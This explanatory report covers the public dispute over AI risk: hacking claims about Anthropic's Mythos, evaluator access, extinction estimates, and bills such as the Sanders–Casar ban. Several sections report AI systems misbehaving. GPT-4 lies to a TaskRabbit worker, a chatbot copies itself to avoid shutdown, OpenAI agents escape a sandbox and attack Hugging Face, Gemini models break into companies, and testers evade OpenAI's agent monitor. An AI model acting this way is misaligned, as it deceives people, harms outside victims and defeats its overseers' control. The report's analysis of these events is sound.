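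Some sceptics went further and doubted that the model had the claimed ability. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, wrote that early independent tests suggested Anthropic's Mythos might be a version of its previous model, Opus 4.6, tuned to do better on a few benchmarks. He thought people should now "almost entirely discount" what AI companies say about their own products. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argued that the documents companies publish with a model are advertising aimed at customers and investors.

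#### What the tests found

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos that same month on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which no model had completed before. Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The institute cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that Mythos could break into a well-guarded company.

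The best evidence about real software came from people who maintain it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found, after an earlier project with Opus 4.6 had turned up 22. The results were much less impressive for Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl. Mythos reported five security flaws in curl, but only one was real, and it was minor. Curl is far smaller than Firefox, and earlier tools had already checked it, so both results can be right. The curl result also shows why the critics wanted an error rate, since four wrong reports out of five waste a lot of a small team's time.

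Anthropic's own safeguards then made testing harder. By June it had publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added protections. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one programming test this happened every time, so the testers learned nothing about Fable 5. Safeguards against criminal use of a dangerous ability can therefore also prevent outsiders from checking whether a model has that ability.

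#### What happened later

By mid-November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, and it attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number exploited also roughly doubled. The figures cover AI tools from every company, so they do not measure Mythos's contribution.

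Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that VulnCheck had counted 217 entries marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded fix. Some of the rest are probably false alarms, and others are waiting for volunteers with little time. Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders repair their software first, but it has done much better at finding flaws than at getting people to repair them.

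On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or describe their methods. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were not affected. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

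The announcement described a frightening ability but withheld the details, a practice critics had objected to in April. This time, though, Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed to The Record within hours that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Both companies also brought forward their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, an expensive step to take just for publicity. The public has to trust the agency until somebody publishes the weakness, at which point mathematicians can check it.

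Newport's suggestion that Mythos was little more than a retuned Opus 4.6 was therefore wrong, and so was the wider expectation that the companies' claims about hacking were hype. Emily Bender's complaint about unsubstantiated claims, which Tech Policy Lab reported, no longer applies to what the companies say about hacking. The demand for error rates is still justified, because nobody can judge from a count of flaws alone how good the tool is or how much work it will create.

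### What did the system do, and who told it to?

When people retell a story about what an AI system did, they often leave out the details a listener needs to judge the story. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, for example, has said on two American television programmes and in the New York Times that GPT-4 got a TaskRabbit worker's help by claiming poor eyesight. He told the story as if the model had thought of hiring someone by itself.

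Quanta Magazine compared this with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that ran the test. The testers had told GPT-4 to hire a human to set up an account with a puzzle-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and a false name, Mary Brown, and dealt with the website for it. When the model lost track halfway through, they reminded it that the worker knew how to solve the puzzles.

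GPT-4 did invent the excuse, however. Quanta attributed this to the many online complaints about how hard the puzzles are for people with poor sight, which made the excuse statistically likely. But OpenAI's system card records that the model, when asked to reason aloud, wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. With a great deal of help, then, GPT-4 lied to a stranger to finish a job, which is less than Harari claimed but more than Quanta's explanation allows. Retellings also tend to leave out the card's main conclusion, that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources on its own.

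On 14 April 2026, Quanta corrected its article, which had misdescribed how the humans guided the model. Outsiders could argue about such details only because the testers had published them.

Geoffrey Hinton told a similar story in London in July 2025, about a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. He concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta magazine pointed to transcripts from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In the transcripts, testers told the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and said that nothing else mattered. They then showed it an email that explained the shutdown and how it might copy itself. Hinton told Quanta that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, so he may have been describing a different test.

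Hinton also argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent will work out that it must survive to reach its goals. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, called this an old assumption that does not fit the intelligent agents we know best. A person sent to fetch coffee does not start hoarding the world's resources. But she also told Quanta that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it were only role-playing. She and Hinton disagree mostly about what happens inside the system, which might matter little to the people it harms.

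Tests with leading instructions are useful because some users will give a model such instructions. They show what the model will do when pushed, but not how often it would do the same thing without being pushed.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident is better evidence on that point because nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack the site. They were supposed to be working on tasks inside a secure test environment. According to *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026), OpenAI admitted in July that the agents had coordinated over several months to get out, then mounted a sustained attack on Hugging Face's systems, calling themselves a "collective".

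The attack almost certainly happened. It had an outside victim, OpenAI published a report on it in late August, and Chris Painter, the president of METR, gave written testimony about it to the US Senate on 30 September. METR grew out of the team that ran the GPT-4 test.

It is much harder for outsiders to establish why the agents did it. They would need OpenAI's logs and training records to find out whether its training had rewarded such behaviour, or whether a simple security lapse explained most of it. According to METR's *Updates*, METR set out on 28 July the questions that a thorough external investigation should answer and the access it might need.

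Outsiders also depend on companies to disclose incidents. Google announced on 18 September that its Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in May without Google's knowledge. The number of published incidents is therefore a minimum. A company that searches its records carefully will also have more incidents to report than one that does not search, so the number of reports is a poor way to rank companies by safety.

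### Where does a 10% chance of extinction come from?

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is his personal estimate, as Franzen noted. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails by watching thousands of pumps, but nobody can observe enough civilisations building superintelligence to estimate how often they survive.

Some people estimate the chance of the disaster by breaking it into steps. The best-known example is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked for Open Philanthropy and has since joined Anthropic. He estimated the chance of each step by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

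| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan and act with great power, at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the dangerous systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| They go on to take power from all of humanity | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

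Multiplying these figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The breakdown shows where people disagree, but the product is very sensitive to small changes in the figures. Lowering each one by ten percentage points would give 1.6%, and raising each by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, would give nearly 13%. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of the fourth step is 55% or 75%.

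Experiments can provide evidence about some of the steps. The results on hacking make the first step look more likely, and tests of whether a company's monitors catch disobedient agents are relevant to the fourth and fifth. But experiments on today's systems provide only limited evidence about how a far more capable system would behave, and the step from great damage to the loss of everything has no precedent.

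#### What the critics object to

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the British science writer Philip Ball was dismayed by how readily journalists accepted the number. He complained that "remarkably" few people asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and that people assumed the technology's makers must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thought the real counter-argument concerned the framing rather than the numbers. In his view, the industry had spent years cultivating a myth of geniuses whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand.

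This is a good explanation of why people believe the figure, but it does not show that the figure is too high. In another article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) gave a reason to think it is. He argued that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. For example, Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because, he wrongly predicted, software would outperform them within five years.

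A 2022 forecasting tournament, however, suggests that AI specialists were better than outsiders at predicting how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. The typical superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while the typical specialist gave 3%, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The tournament also asked both groups whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and the specialists at 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had been too cautious, though the specialists less so. That does not make the specialists right about extinction, and even their 3% was well below Hubinger's figure.

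Steven Pinker, the psychologist who signed the November statement against Anthropic, attacked the scenarios behind the numbers. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins with "AI 2027", the forecast that Scott Alexander helped Daniel Kokotajlo write. In one of its endings, an AI system secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, then sends drones after the people hiding in bunkers. Pinker noted that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI once at one in five and once at one in three, which made extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination for president in 2028.

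Betting odds on Rubio are worth reading because traders who misjudge his chances will lose money in 2028. Forecasters of extinction face no such penalty, since nobody could ever collect on a bet that humanity will die out. But the drones are a weak reason to dismiss the idea of extinction, because any detailed story is less likely than the general outcome it illustrates. A reader can find this one absurd and still think that humanity could die out in some other way.

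Khlaaf's appeal to established risk assessment, which the AI Now Institute summarised, is more practical. In a nuclear plant, for example, engineers list everything that could go wrong, measure how often each part fails and work out which combinations would cause an accident. They must then show a regulator that the total risk is below a limit. Nobody has done anything comparable for extinction by AI, and Khlaaf is right that a researcher's hunch cannot replace that kind of analysis.

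But people who fear extinction can use the same standards to argue for caution, because the standards place the burden of proof on whoever runs the plant. An operator who told Britain's Health and Safety Executive that the probability of an accident was impossible to calculate would not get permission to start. The regulator has long treated a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industry may impose on a member of the public. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% per year, a hundred times that limit. Even if his estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk would still be at the limit.

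This argument makes "nobody can measure it" a poor defence for the companies, though it does not make the estimate more accurate. It also means that Khlaaf and the people she criticises could ask the companies for the same paperwork.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

To check a company's claims, outsiders need to see what it sees, which is why Amodei proposed embedded evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR access like an employee's. It said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

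Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how Anthropic builds its models. Under the same terms, METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

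OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. These terms are still less restrictive than those OpenAI used in June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and the company's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary.

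#### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its first large study under the new access on 5 November. It tested whether AI progress had become faster, which was Amodei's first reason for slowing down. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear right answer. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. As a rough guess, AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

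An outside team broadly supported what Amodei had said, but readers cannot check how it reached that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair concern for anyone who fears a race, but the redactions also show that a few narrow categories can cover most of the key evidence.

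Access did show that Anthropic had worded a public claim more modestly than its private estimate allowed. The company wrote in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same document, in which the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference is small, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, a company trying to frighten the public with its own power would be unlikely to have chosen the more modest wording.

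METR has also disagreed with Anthropic on substance. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

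One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI trying to evade the system that monitors the company's internal agents. They found several ways to do it and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the training runs in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has since said that it monitors every such run for its most capable models.

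#### Pay, staff and the right to stay

Karpf predicted in September that badly paid evaluators would end up applying for jobs at the company they were evaluating. Something close to this happened during METR's first study, when one member of the small team was in job talks with Anthropic and received an offer. That person declined it, METR disclosed the conflict, and a colleague without a conflict reviewed the work. The outcome was honourable, but a bank supervisor in the same position would normally have had to step aside.

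Gyges (2026) made a harsher case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which Karpf quoted with approval. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties could not legally audit a client. METR takes no money from the companies but accepts free use of their models, a benefit Gyges valued in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traced $10 million of METR's funding through the think tank RAND to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

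These ties would trouble any auditor, but Gyges went too far in writing that METR is incapable of being a meaningful check. METR told the public that its host had redacted most of the best evidence and that a warning threshold might have been crossed. An organisation that existed only for show would not have done that. METR has also been more modest about its role than its admirers or its critics. It once had to explain, in the post *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude.

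The objection about staffing has held up better. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, while Anthropic has thousands. The November study took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks to assess a company worth more than a trillion dollars. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it can afford to hire, but few people have the skills, and Anthropic can offer them more.

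Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The data from METR's study are confidential, so another team could repeat the study only if Anthropic embedded that team too.

The lack of legal force may be the hardest problem to answer, though Gyges listed it last and called it the least of the objections. More money could solve the staffing problem, and stricter rules could deal with friendships and job offers, but neither would give METR a right to continue its work. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion and had no power to make Anthropic go ahead with the check.

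## Which rules can both camps support, and where do they still disagree?

Present-harm critics and extinction-risk campaigners both want AI companies to pay for the harm they cause, accept outside audits, report serious incidents and stop punishing whistleblowers. They agree less about data centres and licensing, and least about a pause or a ban on superintelligence. Their joint campaigns have had more success blocking a law both disliked than passing one both wanted.

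### What each camp asks for

The two camps' published demands have overlapped since 2023. In April of that year, weeks after its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause*, which called for mandatory third-party audits, national AI agencies, liability for harm and standards for labelling AI-generated content. In August, the AI Now Institute, EPIC and the campaign group Accountable Tech published *Zero Trust AI Governance*, which called on governments to enforce existing laws, ban some uses and make companies prove that their systems are not harmful. A legislator could support most of both lists without taking a position on how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

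| Measure | Present-harm critics and their allies | Extinction-risk campaigners | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | Support, mainly to compensate victims | Support, mainly to deter recklessness | Many business groups |
| Mandatory outside audits | Support, but doubt that audits are enough | Support | The White House, which has so far preferred a voluntary accord |
| Incident reporting | Support, including for violations of rights | Support, especially for hacking and loss of control | Business groups that want narrower duties |
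| Whistleblower protection | Support | Support | Few in public |
| Limits on data centres | Mostly support | Divided | Trump and much of the industry |
| Licensing of powerful models | Divided, because large companies might capture the licensing agency | Mostly support | Altman since 2025, and libertarians |
| A pause | Few make it a priority | Mostly support | Amodei and Trump |
| A ban on superintelligence | Many doubt that the idea is meaningful | Mostly support | Trump, libertarians and some critics of the AI industry |

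Both camps can support the same measure but disagree about what it should cover. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that injures someone, and protects certain employees who warn of catastrophic risk. The law would do little for an employee who reported a biased hiring tool. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly for high-risk systems, including deaths, damage to infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A single reporting system can therefore serve both camps if legislators define incidents broadly enough to include both kinds of harm.

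Extinction-risk campaigners such as Lifland want compulsory audits, but the AI Now Institute warned in 2023 that audits can entrench the industry's power. An auditor might confirm that a welfare algorithm works as designed when the real question is whether the government should use it at all.

The two camps disagree less about licensing than their rhetoric suggests. The AI Now Institute has studied the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines as a possible model for AI, and requiring approval before sale is close to requiring a licence. The camps differ more over which systems should need approval. Extinction-risk campaigners usually start with the models that take the most computing power to train, while present-harm critics start with uses that can ruin someone's life, however small the model. Lifland accepts that decisions to block a model would involve contested judgements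 and many serious problems, but he prefers that to letting companies weigh the risks of their own work.

### The campaign to protect state laws

The clearest joint success was the Senate's vote in July 2025 to remove the ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Consumer Reports, EPIC and the National Association of Attorneys General had objected to the ban. Chen and Oduro (2025) argued in a Data & Society policy brief that such a ban would block rules on unfair decisions in government programmes, landlords' rent-setting algorithms and sexual deepfakes. Encode and the Future of Life Institute, which worry more about catastrophe, also campaigned against it, and Amodei opposed it in the New York Times.

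Supporters of the ban on state AI laws feared that differing state rules would hold American companies back in the race with China, as Center for Data Innovation's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025) argued. Concern about present harms probably did more than fear of extinction to turn the vote against the ban. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator from Tennessee who helped to defeat it, wanted to protect children and her state's musicians, whose voices AI can imitate. An attempt to revive the ban through the annual defence bill also failed in December 2025.

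Such an alliance is easier to hold together against a ban than in a negotiation. By June 2026, Blackburn was reportedly discussing a bargain with the White House in which Congress would override state AI laws and also pass bills on children's online safety and digital replicas of people. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank that favours overriding state laws, objected that the bargain could sabotage the debate on each subject. The bargain could also split the alliance, because a group that works only on child safety might accept it, while groups that rely on state laws against discrimination or catastrophic risk would be worse off.

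### Statements against superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement on superintelligence, which more than 50,000 people went on to sign. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. The signers include Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The introduction mentions the loss of jobs, civil liberties and dignity as well as extinction, so people could have signed because of any of these concerns.

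No government adopted the prohibition, but the statement gave politicians something to cite. The institute then sought out organisations as well as individuals. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, alongside ControlAI and PauseAI. SAG-AFTRA has an immediate interest in AI replicas of its members, and it can pursue that interest alongside these other groups without giving anything up.

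### The Sanders–Casar bill

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, have gone furthest in turning these demands into a bill. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, five days before Coxon resigned, so his warning cannot have prompted it. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited the attacks by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and criticized OpenAI for taking nearly two weeks to discover its own breach.

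The bill, which they introduced on 23 September, has five main parts:

- **A permanent ban.** Nobody could build or deploy a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
- **A ban on warning signs.** The ban extends to any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
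- **A pause.** Work on advanced AI would stop at once and resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, as Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported.
- **Penalties.** Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their plan, called the "corporate death penalty".
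- **Diplomacy.** The United States would seek international agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere, and would use export controls to hinder its development abroad.

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 calculations. The EU's AI Act presumes that models above the same threshold pose systemic risks. By outside estimates, GPT-4 had already passed that threshold when it was released in March 2023, so the pause would cover even new models no larger than ones the public has used for years. Casar stressed that the pause would not stop all AI, and he expected the technology to bring medical breakthroughs.

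#### Who supports it and who doesn't

Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrain. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in existential catastrophe.

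The environmental group Food & Water Watch is relevant to the diversion claim because it apparently saw no need to choose between warning about future AI and objecting to present harms. Its petition *Congress: It's Time to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* repeats Hubinger's 10% estimate and also accuses the industry of ruining communities with "dirty AI data centers". However, the petition attributes one researcher's guess to "top AI scientists", which is the kind of repetition that critics of the number dislike.

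The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI hype, rejected the plan the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he wrote that a permanent ban by one country was too broad and would leave the United States behind, and that the proposal neglected current risks. But he wanted an AI agency and thought a pause of perhaps several years might be necessary. He preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute that would let companies build more powerful systems only after showing an independent authority that they could control them. Marcus and Aguirre disagree about much, but both would put the burden of proof on companies, as *Zero Trust AI Governance* did.

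ITIF (2026) opposed the bill altogether, arguing that it would delay medical research and keep prices high for American families. Roll Call reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable agreement between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, praised the bill's sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

The most detailed attack came from the libertarian magazine Reason. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) pointed out that one of the six precursor traits is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors had said in their own press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. The bill would ban developing, funding or even possessing a system with that trait, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations.

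Reason's reading of the text is persuasive, though some supporters would welcome the result. If AI systems might become uncontrollable soon after they automate research, a ban that takes effect only at superintelligence comes too late. But an earlier ban would leave prosecutors to decide what "greatly" means. The sponsors' early summary was broader still, because it defined superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" people across a wide range of tasks, which current models arguably do.

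The bill has little chance in a Congress that has failed to agree on much milder rules. In November Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone might attract Republicans in the new Congress. It would also be closer to what Amodei wants, since he has proposed a speed limit for the same purpose. But it would do nothing for people whose complaint is a false arrest or higher electricity prices.

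### Data centre campaigns

By 2026 more than 800 community groups in 49 US states were organising against data centres, and their number had more than doubled in the first three months of the year. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Those totals include delayed projects, some of which may still go ahead. In a Gallup poll that May, seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre near their community.

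These campaigns have already produced a bill that combines the two camps' concerns. In March 2026 Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, proposed to halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes a law that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people" (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*). That law would have to protect workers, privacy and civil rights as well as the future of humanity. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, also cited the 2023 pause letter and remarks by Musk, Hassabis and Amodei about slowing down. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that Bannon opposes data centres too.

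Extinction-risk campaigners disagree about whether to join local campaigns against data centres. One argument for joining is that these campaigns can attract more support. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and ended a project. In a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, the research group Social Change Lab measured how far different harms move people to act. On its index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. Another argument is that delaying data centres may also delay new AI models.

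The case against joining is that neighbours and extinction-risk campaigners want different things. A developer can offer cheaper electricity, quieter cooling and a new school, and residents who accept get what they wanted, but the data centre still trains the same models. Companies can also build in another state or country, because a model doesn't have to be trained near the people who use it. Any campaigners who think the water figures are exaggerated would have to repeat claims they don't believe or correct their new allies in public. Once data centres become a cause of the left, Republicans who might have supported a limit on superintelligence could turn against both causes, although Bannon's position suggests that this hasn't happened yet.

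Lifland's group prefers a more precise measure, a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. The cap would slow the work that campaigners fear most and still let companies run chatbots for customers, but it would not help families who live beside noisy cooling plants.

### Harms that add up to a catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh tries to join the two concerns in theory in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She distinguishes *decisive* risk, in which an event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system ends or permanently cripples humanity, from *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until it can no longer survive a shock. In her example, manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and violations of rights make one another worse. Society then collapses after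 an attack on electricity grids that it would have survived if it were healthy.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a society faces ten serious crises in a century, each with a 1% chance of destroying it. The chance that at least one destroys it is about 10%. If years of smaller harms raise the danger of each crisis to 3%, that chance rises to about 26%, even though none of the smaller harms could have destroyed the society alone.

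If Kasirzadeh is right, work on disinformation or biased policing also reduces existential risk, and neither camp can call the other's work a distraction. AlgorithmWatch reached a similar conclusion about weakened democracies. Some researchers who fear losing control of AI have moved closer to this view. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose their influence over the economy and the state as AI replaces them, without a sudden takeover.

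Someone who fears a sudden takeover can object that a collapse need not be permanent, since societies have recovered from plagues and world wars. The remedies differ too. Honest elections might not stop a system that can already outwit its operators, and Hubinger's ten-year horizon may leave little time for slow repairs.

Present-harm critics have a different reason to be wary. In Kasirzadeh's argument, a wrongful arrest matters more because it is a step towards collapse, but Angela Lipps deserved a remedy for hers even if it had no effect on civilisation. A government that ranked harms by their contribution to collapse might put her case near the bottom. The theory is also hard to test, because almost any bad news can count as evidence of accumulation. Testing it would require a way to measure how much a particular harm weakens society's ability to recover.

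### What the disagreement is about

People in this dispute may disagree more about what will happen than about values, although they often accuse each other of having the wrong values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted in December 2025) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models broke each guest's argument into a chain of premises and classified each premise as a current fact, forecast, cause, definition or value. The study then paired optimists with pessimists to find the premises on which they contradicted each other.

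About 40% of the underlying disagreements on extinction were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can control superintelligence permanently, while Yann LeCun thinks the risks are manageable. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. Disagreements about jobs were also mostly about forecasts and causes. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship.

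Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains and found nothing the models had invented. But the study compares optimists with pessimists, which doesn't quite match the division between the two camps. A present-harm critic might doubt that AI will cause extinction but still be deeply pessimistic about AI, and might object mainly to the attention that extinction gets. That objection is partly about what people owe to victims today, which the study did not examine. Guests on a technology podcast are also unlikely to include many people harmed by an algorithm.

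#### Do AI systems have goals?

Sanders's office quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, including "We should obey collective". An extinction-risk campaigner may read these messages as a sign that training can produce goals nobody chose. A critic such as Bender would more likely say that a system trained on human writing produced a dramatic sentence, and that OpenAI failed to secure its network.

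Both readings support rules on containment, record-keeping and liability, but they lead to different policies for more capable systems. If the attack was mainly a security failure, ordinary engineering and enforcement should be able to prevent the next one. If training gives systems lasting goals, a more capable system may learn to defeat the same protections, so it makes more sense to limit how capable systems become.

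#### Should anyone be able to download a powerful model?

The two camps disagree about *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. Fight for the Future wants rules that address AI harm without undermining open-source models or entrenching the largest companies. Extinction-risk campaigners reply that nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copies. The Sanders–Casar bill covers possession, so someone who downloaded a model with a precursor trait could be breaking the law.

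The camps are not united on whether to restrict open AI models. In a 2024 article in Nature, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that "open" AI still depends on computing power and data that a few large companies control, so it does less for competition than its supporters think. Open image models have also made sexual deepfakes easier to produce. A workable compromise might restrict only models that fail tests for specific dangers, but the camps would still have to agree on the tests.

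### Who should decide?

Both camps distrust companies that write their own rules, but they disagree about who should write them instead. The Sanders–Casar bill would rely on a federal department with expert advisers. Gebru and her colleagues wanted the people most affected by AI to have a say. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, proposed a citizens' assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Such assemblies usually consist of people chosen by lottery who hear and debate evidence before making recommendations.

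Their argument comes from game theory. Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Landemore and Tang think it is a *stag hunt*, in which both sides prefer to cooperate but each is afraid to do so alone. The numbers in this invented example show how much a country gains from each outcome.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
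|---|---|---|
| Country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

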